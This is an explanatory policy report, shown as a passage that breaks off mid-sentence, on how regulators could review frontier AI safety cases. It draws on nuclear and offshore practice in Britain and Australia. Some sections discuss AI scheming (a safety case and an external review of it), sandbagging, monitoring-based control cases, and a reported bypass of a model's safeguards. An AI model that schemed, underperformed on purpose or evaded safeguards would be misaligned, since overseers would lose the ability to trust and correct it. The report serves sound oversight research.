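# How regulators could review frontier AI safety cases: who reviews, when, how fast, and who settles disputes

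## What a safety case is and what a regulator's review must do

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from older hazardous industries. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a company could follow every design rule without examining what might go wrong in its own plant. Safety cases developed as an alternative in which the company makes the argument and someone else checks it. In nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals, a regulator must approve the case before it licenses a company to build or run a facility, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines how safety cases might apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

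Many papers on AI safety cases take their definition of a safety case from a British defence standard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) quotes the standard, under which the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and must show that the system is safe for one particular use and setting. Test results and checklists of good practices do not meet that definition on their own, because the developer must still explain why they show that the system is safe enough. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

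Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases improve safety, though practitioners mostly think they do. Critics worry mainly about false assurance, because an adequate case is very difficult to write and a bad one is difficult to catch. This makes the regulator's review especially important.

### Claim, argument, evidence

Suppose a developer wants to release a chat model and says that it cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Stripped down, the safety case would look something like this:

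- Claim: the model, as released, does not meaningfully raise a novice's chance of making a biological weapon.
- Argument: the claim holds if three smaller claims hold. The developer has found the main routes by which a novice might use the model. On those routes, a novice with the model does hardly better than a novice with an internet connection. And the tests resemble real use, including whatever improvements come after release.
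- Evidence: experts' analysis of the routes, trials with real novices, and forecasts of how much better the model could get.

Buhl and colleagues add a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument is valid, and an objective that defines "safe enough". In their sketch, risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more.

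*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the middle claim. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

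That result offers limited reassurance, because with so few finishers it is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models date from mid-2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that earlier studies have become outdated quickly. It also describes another study in which systems without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks. A developer releasing a model in December 2026 could still cite the trial, but it would also need to argue that the result applies to a much stronger model.

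At some point that argument fails and the developer has to make a different one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates an inability case (the model can't do it) from a control case (the model could, but safeguards prevent it). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a control case for misuse by novices. A hypothetical developer admits that its model is dangerous but argues that refusals, monitoring and account bans keep the risk below a threshold. To support that conclusion, the developer must also show that the people hired to break the safeguards are more competent than the average novice attacker, that the model behaves in tests as it does after release, and that the company can fix a failing safeguard within a set period (a month in the example).

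A long chain of claims is fragile because every claim has to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a case about cyberattacks with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, confidence in the fragment is the product of the confidence in each, so 95% confidence in each component gives only about 70% confidence in the fragment. Reaching 95% for the fragment requires about 99.3% for each component, and a full case has many more than seven. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that a case might do better if it offers several separate arguments for the same claim.

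### Reviewing the argument and testing the model

Reviewing a safety case means asking whether its conclusion would follow even if every reported score were correct. This differs from testing a model, which means setting it tasks, scoring its answers and trying to get round its safeguards. Reviewers also do some testing. Buhl and colleagues want them to reproduce a selection of the developer's evaluations, but only after asking whether the case's smaller claims imply its main claim and whether the evidence is relevant to those smaller claims.

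An April 2026 review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the work for three months. None of the steps they list involved running the model.

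DeepMind's argument had two parts. The first was that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly a grasp of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. The second was that tests indicated Gemini lacked one or the other. A testing team could have spent all three months on the second part, but the reviewers challenged the first with counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. (Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike damage exceeds it.) Neither incident took any stealth; privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls were enough. If careless people can do that much damage under normal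 oversight, a model may not need exceptional stealth either, and no test score would have revealed that gap in the argument.

The reviewers found moderate support in the tests for the claim that Gemini does poorly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment.

This is one review, by people who set out to show that the system was unsafe and then judged the value of their own work. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in a release decision or meant it as research. Reading the paper, unlike testing the model, cannot reveal that a score is wrong or that the model did badly on purpose. A regulator probably needs people who can do both, and they may not be the same people.

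### Why the developer is a poor judge of its own case

People who have spent months building a system and arguing for its safety tend to notice the evidence that supports their view. Buhl and colleagues draw a core lesson from other industries that errors and confirmation bias can spoil a safety case without a capable review body. They cite, among other sources, the official inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Barrett, Fox and colleagues write that developers have "inevitable blindspots" and recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

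Financial incentives push the same way, since a failed case delays a product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how self-assessment has gone elsewhere. They also note that developers who let assessors in can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a knowledge gap between the people who carry out a company's safety measures and essentially everyone else, including governments, customers and even the company's own board.

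This gap in knowledge is also the best reason to let the developer write the case, since anyone else would know less. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the same arrangement in California's law, where companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies verify. The arrangement works only if the verifier can examine evidence beyond the case itself. Even an independent reviewer who reads only the case is relying on the developer's selection of evidence.

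### Compliance review and adequacy review

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing the risks of its models. A compliance review assesses whether the company followed its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough for the risk. Homewood and colleagues make this distinction and write only about compliance.

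A company can pass a compliance review and still fail an adequacy review. In the biology example, a compliance reviewer would check that the developer ran the promised novice trial on time and sent the results to the right executive. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether a trial with nine finishers could have detected dangerous help at all.

Compliance review is still worth having. It is cheaper and requires less judgement, and Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit. But companies also find it easier to promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had committed to roughly annual outside reviews limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and that the Emirati company G42 had promised annual external audits of compliance. OpenAI had promised outside stress tests of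 its safeguards, which come closer to reviewing adequacy, but no audit of whether it follows its framework.

A safety case almost by definition calls for a review of adequacy. Buhl and colleagues insist that the case must both show adherence to a framework and explain why adherence keeps the risk acceptable. So a regulator that has the staff and powers only for compliance work is not equipped to review safety cases, regardless of how its statute describes the job.

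### The law in December 2026

Existing laws mostly require frontier developers to disclose their practices. California's SB 53 (September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (July 2026) all rely on published frameworks and incident reports. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a March 2026 amendment brought New York's law close to California's. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, starting on 1 January 2028 according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of compliance. Congress has passed no equivalent law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, reports testing agreements between five developers and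 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order in June 2026 made early government access to models voluntary. The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law and require developers to assess and reduce risks, but the Act's text does not mandate outside evaluation. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that its AI Security Institute has "no legislative basis".

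None of these regimes appears to require that a regulator accept a safety case before a model is released. Illinois requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new frontier model, but LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, lists no approval step. California's SB 1047 came closer. It contained deployment prohibitions, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The nine frameworks that CSIS compares include no Chinese law, so this finding covers only the United States, the EU and Britain.

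### What a reviewing regulator would need

A government that wanted to go further would face three institutional problems that Buhl and colleagues describe. It would have to appoint or create a body to review the safety cases. That body would need secure storage, because it would hold some of the industry's most sensitive documents. It would also need checks on its own power, such as appeals or regular audits.

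The body would then need people who understand both frontier models and risk assessment, the power to demand information, and access to the models. Hiring these experts may require salaries well above the usual public scale. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a provisional body start by giving advice and feedback, and gain decision-making powers once it has had practice. That seems sensible, although it leaves open who decides in the meantime.

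The third problem Buhl and colleagues raise is how to involve third parties, who could supply evidence for a safety case, answer a specific question for the reviewer, review the whole case, or write an opposing "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. They see this as a goal for a mature system and would not delay adopting safety cases to achieve it.

Solving all three problems would still leave much of the design open. For example, someone might object that the trial supporting the biology case used models much weaker than the one awaiting release.

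The reviewer who raises that objection could be a government employee, a licensed outside assessor of the kind the US FRONTIER Act bill provides for, a member of a standing expert panel, or part of a team assigned to attack the case. These reviewers would differ in what they can see and in what they stand to lose by objecting.

When a review happens determines what an objection can still change. If a reviewer objects before training, the developer can easily plan a new trial. The same objection just before a public launch causes a crisis, and by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if it never leaves the company.

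How long a review may take is a separate and difficult choice. The trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues needed about four person-months for a single round of comments, and they leave open whether a review could go faster. A regulator can set a shorter deadline, but it must then specify what happens to the model if the deadline passes without a decision.

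The developer may answer that the old trial is good enough. If the reviewer disagrees, the argument could continue indefinitely, so a person or body needs the authority to end it, and the rules must specify whether the model stays on hold until they have ruled.

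## How nuclear and offshore regulators assess safety cases with their own staff

Nuclear and offshore regulators have reviewed safety cases for decades, mostly using specialists they employ. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) covers Britain's nuclear sites. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in partnership with the government's offshore environmental regulator, covers oil and gas installations in British waters. Australia's offshore regulator is the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA).

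None of the three tries to check every part of a safety case. Assessors examine some parts closely and rely on the operator for the rest. The choice of parts therefore matters a great deal, and so does what happens if the operator's facts are wrong.

### Inside an ONR assessment

Hartlepool power station in England has two ageing gas-cooled reactors with cores made of graphite bricks, which lose weight over years of irradiation. In the year to March 2026, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed an updated safety case for this weight loss. According to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the assessment gave it enough confidence to lift a hold point (a stage the operator may not pass until the regulator releases it), so the station could run for longer.

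Every licensed nuclear site must by law have an adequate safety case, and the operator is responsible for it. A top-level document typically sets out the main safety claims, and lower-tier documents contain the arguments and evidence. ONR expects the operator's own safety committee to have approved the submission before ONR receives it.

The lead inspector will usually have met the operator well before then to learn what it plans to ask for and the hazards involved. However, ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) warns inspectors that engaging too early or too often can harm ONR's independence and lead operators to believe that ONR has accepted an immature proposal. If time is short, inspectors may take a mature draft to familiarise themselves with it, but they should give no formal feedback until they receive the final version.

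The lead inspector then decides which specialists to bring in, based on the hazard, the novelty of the proposal, the safety margins, how far the case relies on people acting correctly, and the operator's record. The specialists record their judgements, typically in assessment reports covering their own fields. A project assessment report justifies the overall decision, and an independent inspector checks it before ONR issues the legal instrument.

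Outside contractors can supply technical advice but cannot make the decision. ONR budgeted £8.0 million for technical support in 2025/26 and spent £3.6 million, partly because its own staff did some of the work and partly because reactor design reviews needed less outside help than expected.

### How inspectors choose what to read

*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022), ONR's handbook for this work, advises inspectors to work out what a good submission would contain before reading much of the one they have been given. This advice would transfer to almost any kind of review. An inspector who starts on page one tends to follow the operator's train of thought, and may miss a hazard that the operator forgot. Having an independent list of expectations makes the inspector much more likely to notice omissions, which in Dallas's view are often the most serious shortcomings.

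The inspector then reviews the highest-level claims and arguments broadly, and samples most heavily where the stakes, novelty or uncertainty are high. A few samples may come from less important areas. Dallas particularly recommends what ONR calls a "deep thin slice", in which the inspector follows one narrow subject through every level of the safety case.

At a station like Hartlepool, one such slice might begin with a claim that control rods will still enter the core after the graphite has lost more weight. The inspector could trace that claim to the analysis of how the bricks distort, then to the measurements behind the analysis, and then to the records showing how reliable those measurements were. If the operator has misquoted a source or used an out-of-date model in this slice, it has probably made similar mistakes elsewhere in the safety case.

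Time pressure may reduce the number of slices ONR examines, but Dallas insists it should not make them shallower. ONR decides the scope and depth of the assessment, even when the operator is in a hurry.

Operators sometimes answer an inspector's query in a meeting without producing documents. If the point is central to the case, the inspector should insist on evidence, even if the operator has to repeat the work behind the original claim. On lesser points, ONR can accept a spoken assurance if, for instance, it is purely factual or an earlier inspection has already established it. The record should name the person who gave the assurance, so that ONR can trace it later and the speaker is reminded that they are answering for the company.

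### The standard: good practice and "as low as reasonably practicable"

The specialists judge all this against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, a set of expectations that ranges from leadership to fault analysis and decommissioning. ONR published the current edition in 2014 and revised it in *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020). It consulted on a replacement between July and September 2026, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected publication date.

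Most of the principles in ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) are guidance for inspectors, who choose the ones that fit the facility. An operator can take a different approach if it shows an equivalent level of safety. The draft describes a good safety case as accurate, complete and balanced about its own weaknesses, among other qualities. Under the draft, the operator should also tell the reader when AI has substantially influenced the case's content or analysis.

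The principles rest on a legal duty to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British courts have long interpreted this to mean that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a backup pump costs £3 million and would prevent harm that analysts value at £1 million. The pump would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator may still have to buy it. No statute sets the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and three to one does not obviously qualify, especially if the accident would be severe.

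Inspectors can usually start by comparing the submission with relevant good practice rather than by doing a calculation. Relevant good practice means measures that the regulator has previously judged to satisfy the duty. This works well for a common component such as a pump, which other plants also use. For a novel design, good practice is only a starting point, and the inspector has to use much more judgement.

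ONR then rates formal submissions green, amber or red. Green normally leads to permission. ONR considers withholding permission if the rating is amber, and withholds it if the rating is red. If a red-rated case was meant to justify continued operation, ONR can direct the operator to shut down. The rating applies to the case as formally submitted, so improvements that ONR had to press for during the review do not raise it. This seems a sensible way to stop operators relying on ONR to find and correct their mistakes.

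### Staff, pay and who funds them

ONR employed an average of 658 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025/26. This figure includes support staff as well as inspectors, and covers work on security, transport and nuclear material accounting, so it is a poor measure of how many people safety-case review requires. Median pay was £87,184. Staff costs were £76.5 million, almost three-quarters of total spending.

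The industry supplied £98.5 million (about 93%) of ONR's £105.5 million income, mostly through charges that recover the cost of regulating operators. Operators cannot switch to another nuclear regulator if they dislike a judgement, which removes much of the usual worry about a reviewer depending for money on the company it reviews. HSE also charges offshore companies for its assessment work. In Australia, the parent Act allows regulations to set fees for expenses NOPSEMA incurs (Minister for Resources, *Explanatory Statement, Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*, 2024).

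### Piper Alpha and the British offshore regime

Britain introduced offshore safety cases in response to a disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform. On 6 July 1988, workers there started a pump whose safety valve other workers had removed for maintenance. Gas condensate most likely leaked from the temporary cover where the valve had been, and it exploded. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 people died.

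Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He found serious weaknesses in the permit system, through which the night shift should have learned about the missing valve. He also criticised the government's inspectors, who had visited the platform weeks before the accident. Even allowing for their use of sampling, he thought their inspections were too superficial to be much of a test of safety.

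Lord Cullen's central recommendation was that operators systematically analyse their own major hazards and submit a safety case to a regulator for acceptance. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for promoting oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The government agreed, and the first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992.

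The operator of a production platform, or the owner of a mobile drilling rig, submits a safety case that describes the installation, identifies its major accident hazards and explains how the company controls them. The case must also describe the management system and the arrangements for independent checks on critical equipment. The operator of a new production platform also sends a design notification earlier, while changes are still fairly cheap.

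HSE inspectors manage the assessment and call on specialists in subjects such as wells, structures, fire and explosion, and evacuation. The environmental regulator's staff examine pollution risks. HSE publishes principles and topic guidance for these assessments. The specialists concentrate on the hazards that matter most for the installation and raise questions and deficiencies with the company, which can supply more information or amend the case. If the two regulators are still unsatisfied, they can refuse to accept the case, and the installation may not operate without an accepted one.

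When an offshore regulator accepts a safety case, it judges that the arrangements in the case can control the risks if the company carries them out as described. It does not certify that the platform is safe, or that its valves are in the condition the documents claim. The company remains responsible for safety and cannot use the acceptance as an excuse if there is an accident.

### NOPSEMA's assessment in Australia

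Under NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025), staff first check that the company submitting the case is the registered operator, that the legal basis is clear, and that any independent validation has an agreed scope. NOPSEMA may immediately return a submission that fails these checks.

A lead assessor then judges whether the case is appropriate to the facility and its activities. Assessors always examine some matters in detail. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess the likelihood and consequences, and show that its controls reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable. It must also say which controls are critical to safety and give evidence that it has consulted the workforce. Consultation is useful because the people who work on a platform may know that a procedure in the case isn't followed in practice.

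For a new case or a five-yearly revision, NOPSEMA also examines at least three topics in depth, except in some cases of very limited scope. Wherever possible, at least two of the topics concern specific major accidents, such as a gas explosion or a structural collapse. Assessors choose the topics based on earlier inspections and investigations, risk, uncertainty and the use of new technology. For other revisions, they focus on what has changed and generally do not reassess the whole case.

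NOPSEMA normally asks an operator for further written information no more than twice on a new safety case and once on a revision. If the operator still has not supplied the information, NOPSEMA concludes that it cannot, and assessors should generally reject the case. They can make an exception, for example if someone misunderstood the request, but must record why.

The regulations allow NOPSEMA to accept a safety case with conditions, but it does so only in exceptional circumstances and with its chief executive's agreement. If assessors can't accept a case without conditions, they should treat that as a sign of poor quality and prefer a negative decision.

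This strictness is justified because, after enough rounds of questions, an operator can produce a document that satisfies the assessor without understanding its own plant any better, and by then the assessor has helped to write it. But the limit also means that an assessor who uses both requests to clarify minor points may have to decide on a major one with too little information.

Before rejecting a safety case, NOPSEMA must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to amend and resubmit it, which NOPSEMA interprets as 180 days or fewer. If the resubmitted case also fails, NOPSEMA need not offer another chance to revise it, but the operator can start again with a new submission. If NOPSEMA rejects a revision to an existing case, the earlier accepted case stays in force, although NOPSEMA must in some circumstances consider whether to withdraw it.

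Once a case is in force, the operator may carry out only the activities it covers. Working without a case in force is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors need not prove intent. The operator must keep the case up to date and revise it at least every five years. *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025), published by the regulator NOPSEMA, describes the safety case as a "living" document.

### When the operator's information is wrong

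NOPSEMA's assessors work on "a fundamental assumption" that the information in the safety case is generally correct. If an operator writes that it inspects a gas pipe for corrosion every six months, the assessor asks whether inspecting that often would be enough to control the risk. Assessors mostly leave it to others to check that the inspections happen.

The assumption is hard to avoid. NOPSEMA has 90 days to respond to a new case and 30 for a revision, and a small team cannot repeat years of engineering work in that time. The law also makes the operator responsible for the facility because the operator knows the most about it. NOPSEMA makes the assumption only in general, and it can take account of other relevant information, including its inspectors' findings, if that information is current and correct.

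Still, it means acceptance depends on facts the assessors may not have checked. They have a fair chance of catching a bad argument, but they could accept a well-argued case that rests on false information.

Inspection is the main protection. Inspectors visit a facility, read the maintenance records, question the crew and compare what they find with the accepted safety case. ONR applies the same idea in its assessments. Dallas warns inspectors that a plant may differ from its paperwork and asks them to test the operator's claims, preferably by inspection. Three or four samples are usually enough, and the inspector should choose them, because an operator might show only its best work. An inspector who finds a weakness should look for the same fault elsewhere.

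If 30% of an operator's claims are false and an inspector picks four at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one false claim is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The chance falls to 34% if 10% of the claims are false, and to 4% if only one in a hundred is. Inspectors do better than random because they choose claims they think are likely to be wrong. But sampling is a much better way to detect a careless organisation than to find a single wrong number, which can be enough to cause an accident in a high-hazard industry.

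NOPSEMA can also require independent validation of a new facility or a significant change to an existing one. The operator and NOPSEMA agree the scope before the operator submits the case. Competent, sufficiently independent validators then examine the design, construction or installation within that scope and give a written opinion on whether it includes the protective measures it should. NOPSEMA checks both the opinion and the validators' credentials. Where NOPSEMA has required validation, its *Safety cases and validation* makes an adequate one a condition of acceptance. If NOPSEMA does not receive one within 60 days of the end of the assessment, it will ordinarily reject the case.

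Validators can check what the assessors take on trust, but only within the agreed scope. Their opinion also applies to a new or changed facility only at a particular time. A validator who confirms that a fire-water system meets its specification cannot promise that someone will maintain the pumps six years later.

Britain covers that later period with verification. The company lists the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident or make one worse, and independent specialists examine that equipment throughout the installation's life. The company appoints and pays these specialists, so their independence needs some protection.

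Even with these layers, an installation's actual condition can differ widely from what its safety case describes. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 British offshore installations in a programme on the upkeep of safety-critical equipment. The installations were already under the safety case regime, but inspectors still found widespread problems with maintenance and the physical state of the plant. This is evidence against relying on a safety case's acceptance, though it also shows that the regulator's own staff found problems the documents had not revealed.

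### Two failures and their inquiries

In August 2009 a well at the Montara field, off north-western Australia, began leaking oil and gas, and the leak lasted about ten weeks. Everyone on the rig and platform escaped. The commission of inquiry, which reported in 2010, traced the blowout to a defective cement barrier deep in the well. The operator had not tested the barrier properly and had never installed one of the caps meant to provide further protection.

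NOPSEMA's predecessor regulated safety on the facilities, but a department of the Northern Territory government approved the well plans. The commission found that the department had taken a minimal view of its job and had approved a drilling programme that it should have refused. The way the department worked made it unlikely to discover the operator's poor practices. Australia responded by making the national regulator responsible for wells too, and NOPSEMA took its present form in 2012.

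Review by government staff failed at Montara, even though Australia already used offshore safety cases. Officials received the operator's documents and had the power to object, but they did not probe hard enough. The division of work also mattered, because the body that approved the well was not the one with the most developed safety-case practice.

Fourteen people died when a Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. It also found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, which did much of the work on the safety case, had left a large share of the hazards open or unclassified while presenting the task as finished. The defence company QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without checking it properly. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft must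 be safe because it had flown for decades, so they used the safety case to document that belief.

Nimrod had no outside regulator comparable to ONR, so the disaster is less informative about in-house assessors than about safety cases that nobody seriously challenges. ONR still incorporated lessons from the review into its guide for inspecting how operators produce their safety cases.

### Do these regimes reduce accidents?

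The evidence that safety cases made offshore work safer is suggestive at best. British waters have seen no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regime began, and reported oil and gas releases have fallen substantially since the 1990s. But after 1988 companies also fitted better emergency shutdown valves and rewrote their permit systems, and the disaster gave them a strong reason to take safety seriously. The effect of safety cases is hard to separate from these other changes. Disasters of that size are also so rare that three decades without one is only weak evidence.

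International comparisons have the same difficulty. The Montara blowout happened in 2009 in Australia, which had a safety case regime. The Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people the following year in American waters, where no equivalent regime existed. Some people took Deepwater Horizon as evidence that safety case regimes prevent accidents, but two accidents in very different industries and legal systems can't settle the question.

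ONR concluded that the total number of events reported from April 2001 to March 2015 had risen in recent years but the number with nuclear safety significance had not, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulator charts progress of event reporting*. The rising total could reflect more honest reporting, more safety problems, or both. The lack of a rise in significant events is mildly reassuring, but without a comparison group it cannot show how many accidents the safety cases prevented.

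An incident at Torness, in Scotland, shows that safety also depends on what the operator does after its safety case is accepted. In November 2023, four of a reactor's eight gas circulators initially failed to run on their variable speed drives after a planned shutdown. The other four provided adequate cooling, and the failure did not breach the limits in the safety case. But investigators found that the company had been too slow to carry out corrective actions after a similar event earlier that year. *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), which ONR wrote for the UK energy department (DESNZ), records the incident at level 2 on the seven-level international scale.

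Hartlepool shows the same limit. ONR increased its regulatory attention to the station in March 2025, partly because of problems producing safety cases, and increased it again after performance deteriorated. During the same period, it accepted that the station could run its graphite cores for longer. These decisions are compatible, since a company can make an adequate argument about one hazard while struggling to manage a site. But anyone who read only the successful graphite submission would have judged the station far too favourably.

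A government-commissioned review in 2025 criticised the British nuclear sector's approach to risk as overly cautious, and ministers promised to "reset" it, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. ONR has since cut the word count of its technical guides for inspectors by an average of 36% and secured promises from operators to simplify how they structure safety cases. Shorter cases might be easier to challenge, but simplification could weaken the review if it also removes evidence that an inspector would have used to examine a narrow part of the case in depth.

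## Government staff as reviewers of frontier AI

Britain's nuclear regulator can demand documents, withhold permission and order a reactor to shut down, and it charges operators for most of its work. No government body that reviews frontier AI can do all of that. The closest are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office, which differ mainly in how much legal power backs their technical staff.

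### Britain's institute tests but cannot compel

The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, by agreement with the developers. The AI minister told Parliament that it has more than 100 technical specialists, who in October were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The October Budget package included £120 million for the institute (Ingham, 2026, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*), which would be £30 million a year even if spread over four years.

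The weak point is access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. Its access also depends on the US government. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. It is hard to imagine ONR losing access to a British reactor at a foreign government's request.

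The British institute also has no enforcement powers, so it cannot order a developer to act on what it finds. If its testers easily break a safeguard, they can tell the company, and the company decides what to do. RAND, an American research institute, studied how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, and counts enforcement among four elements critical to compliance.

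Even with a nuclear inspector's legal powers, an AI examiner would often have no established good practice to compare a safety case with. On 30 November the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

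### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered the problem of missing powers in October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of four developers, and finally from the institute, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

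The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks later. The report praises the institute's work but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will learn of incidents, or that anyone will act when public and company safety assessments differ.

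The last problem is the most serious for safety cases, because the developer could release the model even if the institute thought the novice trial was too small to support the biology case.

The committee identifies ten gaps in British law and makes recommendations on each. Together, several of these recommendations would create most of a safety-case regime. The committee finds that Britain lacks statutory access to models, independent verification of developers' safety claims, and any requirement for evidence of safety before release. It also wants better controls on training and internal deployment, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. Its broader approaches include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would give a reviewer a legal standard to apply.

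The committee says that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The first gap it lists is the lack of a definition of acceptable risk. Without one, a reviewer with every other power would still have to guess what "safe enough" meant.

Two months earlier, the chair of another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had gone further on institutions. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the chair called for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce its rules. It is less clear whether the AI Security Institute should become that regulator. Developers currently invite its researchers in, and might be more guarded if those researchers could block a product. But the September episode suggests that developers' goodwill is not very dependable either.

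By convention the government has two months to reply to a committee report, which gives it until mid-January 2027. Ministers have so far kept their options open. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) promised to keep the full range of interventions under consideration. At the end of November the prime minister called for international agreement on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. At home, however, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the institute's evaluations as something the prime minister is "offering" to companies.

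On 3 December a Foreign Office minister answered a question about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. In his answer, *USA: Anthropic* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), he described the institute's relationships with developers and its continued testing before deployment, but did not promise any new powers.

### In Washington, the examiners and the power are in different places

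CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models that developers choose to submit. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and doubts that this is enough to assess models systematically. Sexton also notes that a developer can withdraw from the arrangement at any time.

The US government as a whole is much less constrained. In June 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after another company had found a way around the model's safeguards. The officials who received that company's warning had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, according to Sexton. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asserts that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria.

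If that is right, the United States already has government vetting, but without a safety case or a published standard, and the people who know most about the model may have little part in the decision. If reviewers don't write down their objections, the developer can't answer them.

### What the EU AI Office gained in August 2026

The AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three. The EU AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but the European Commission, which acts through the office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now do four things:

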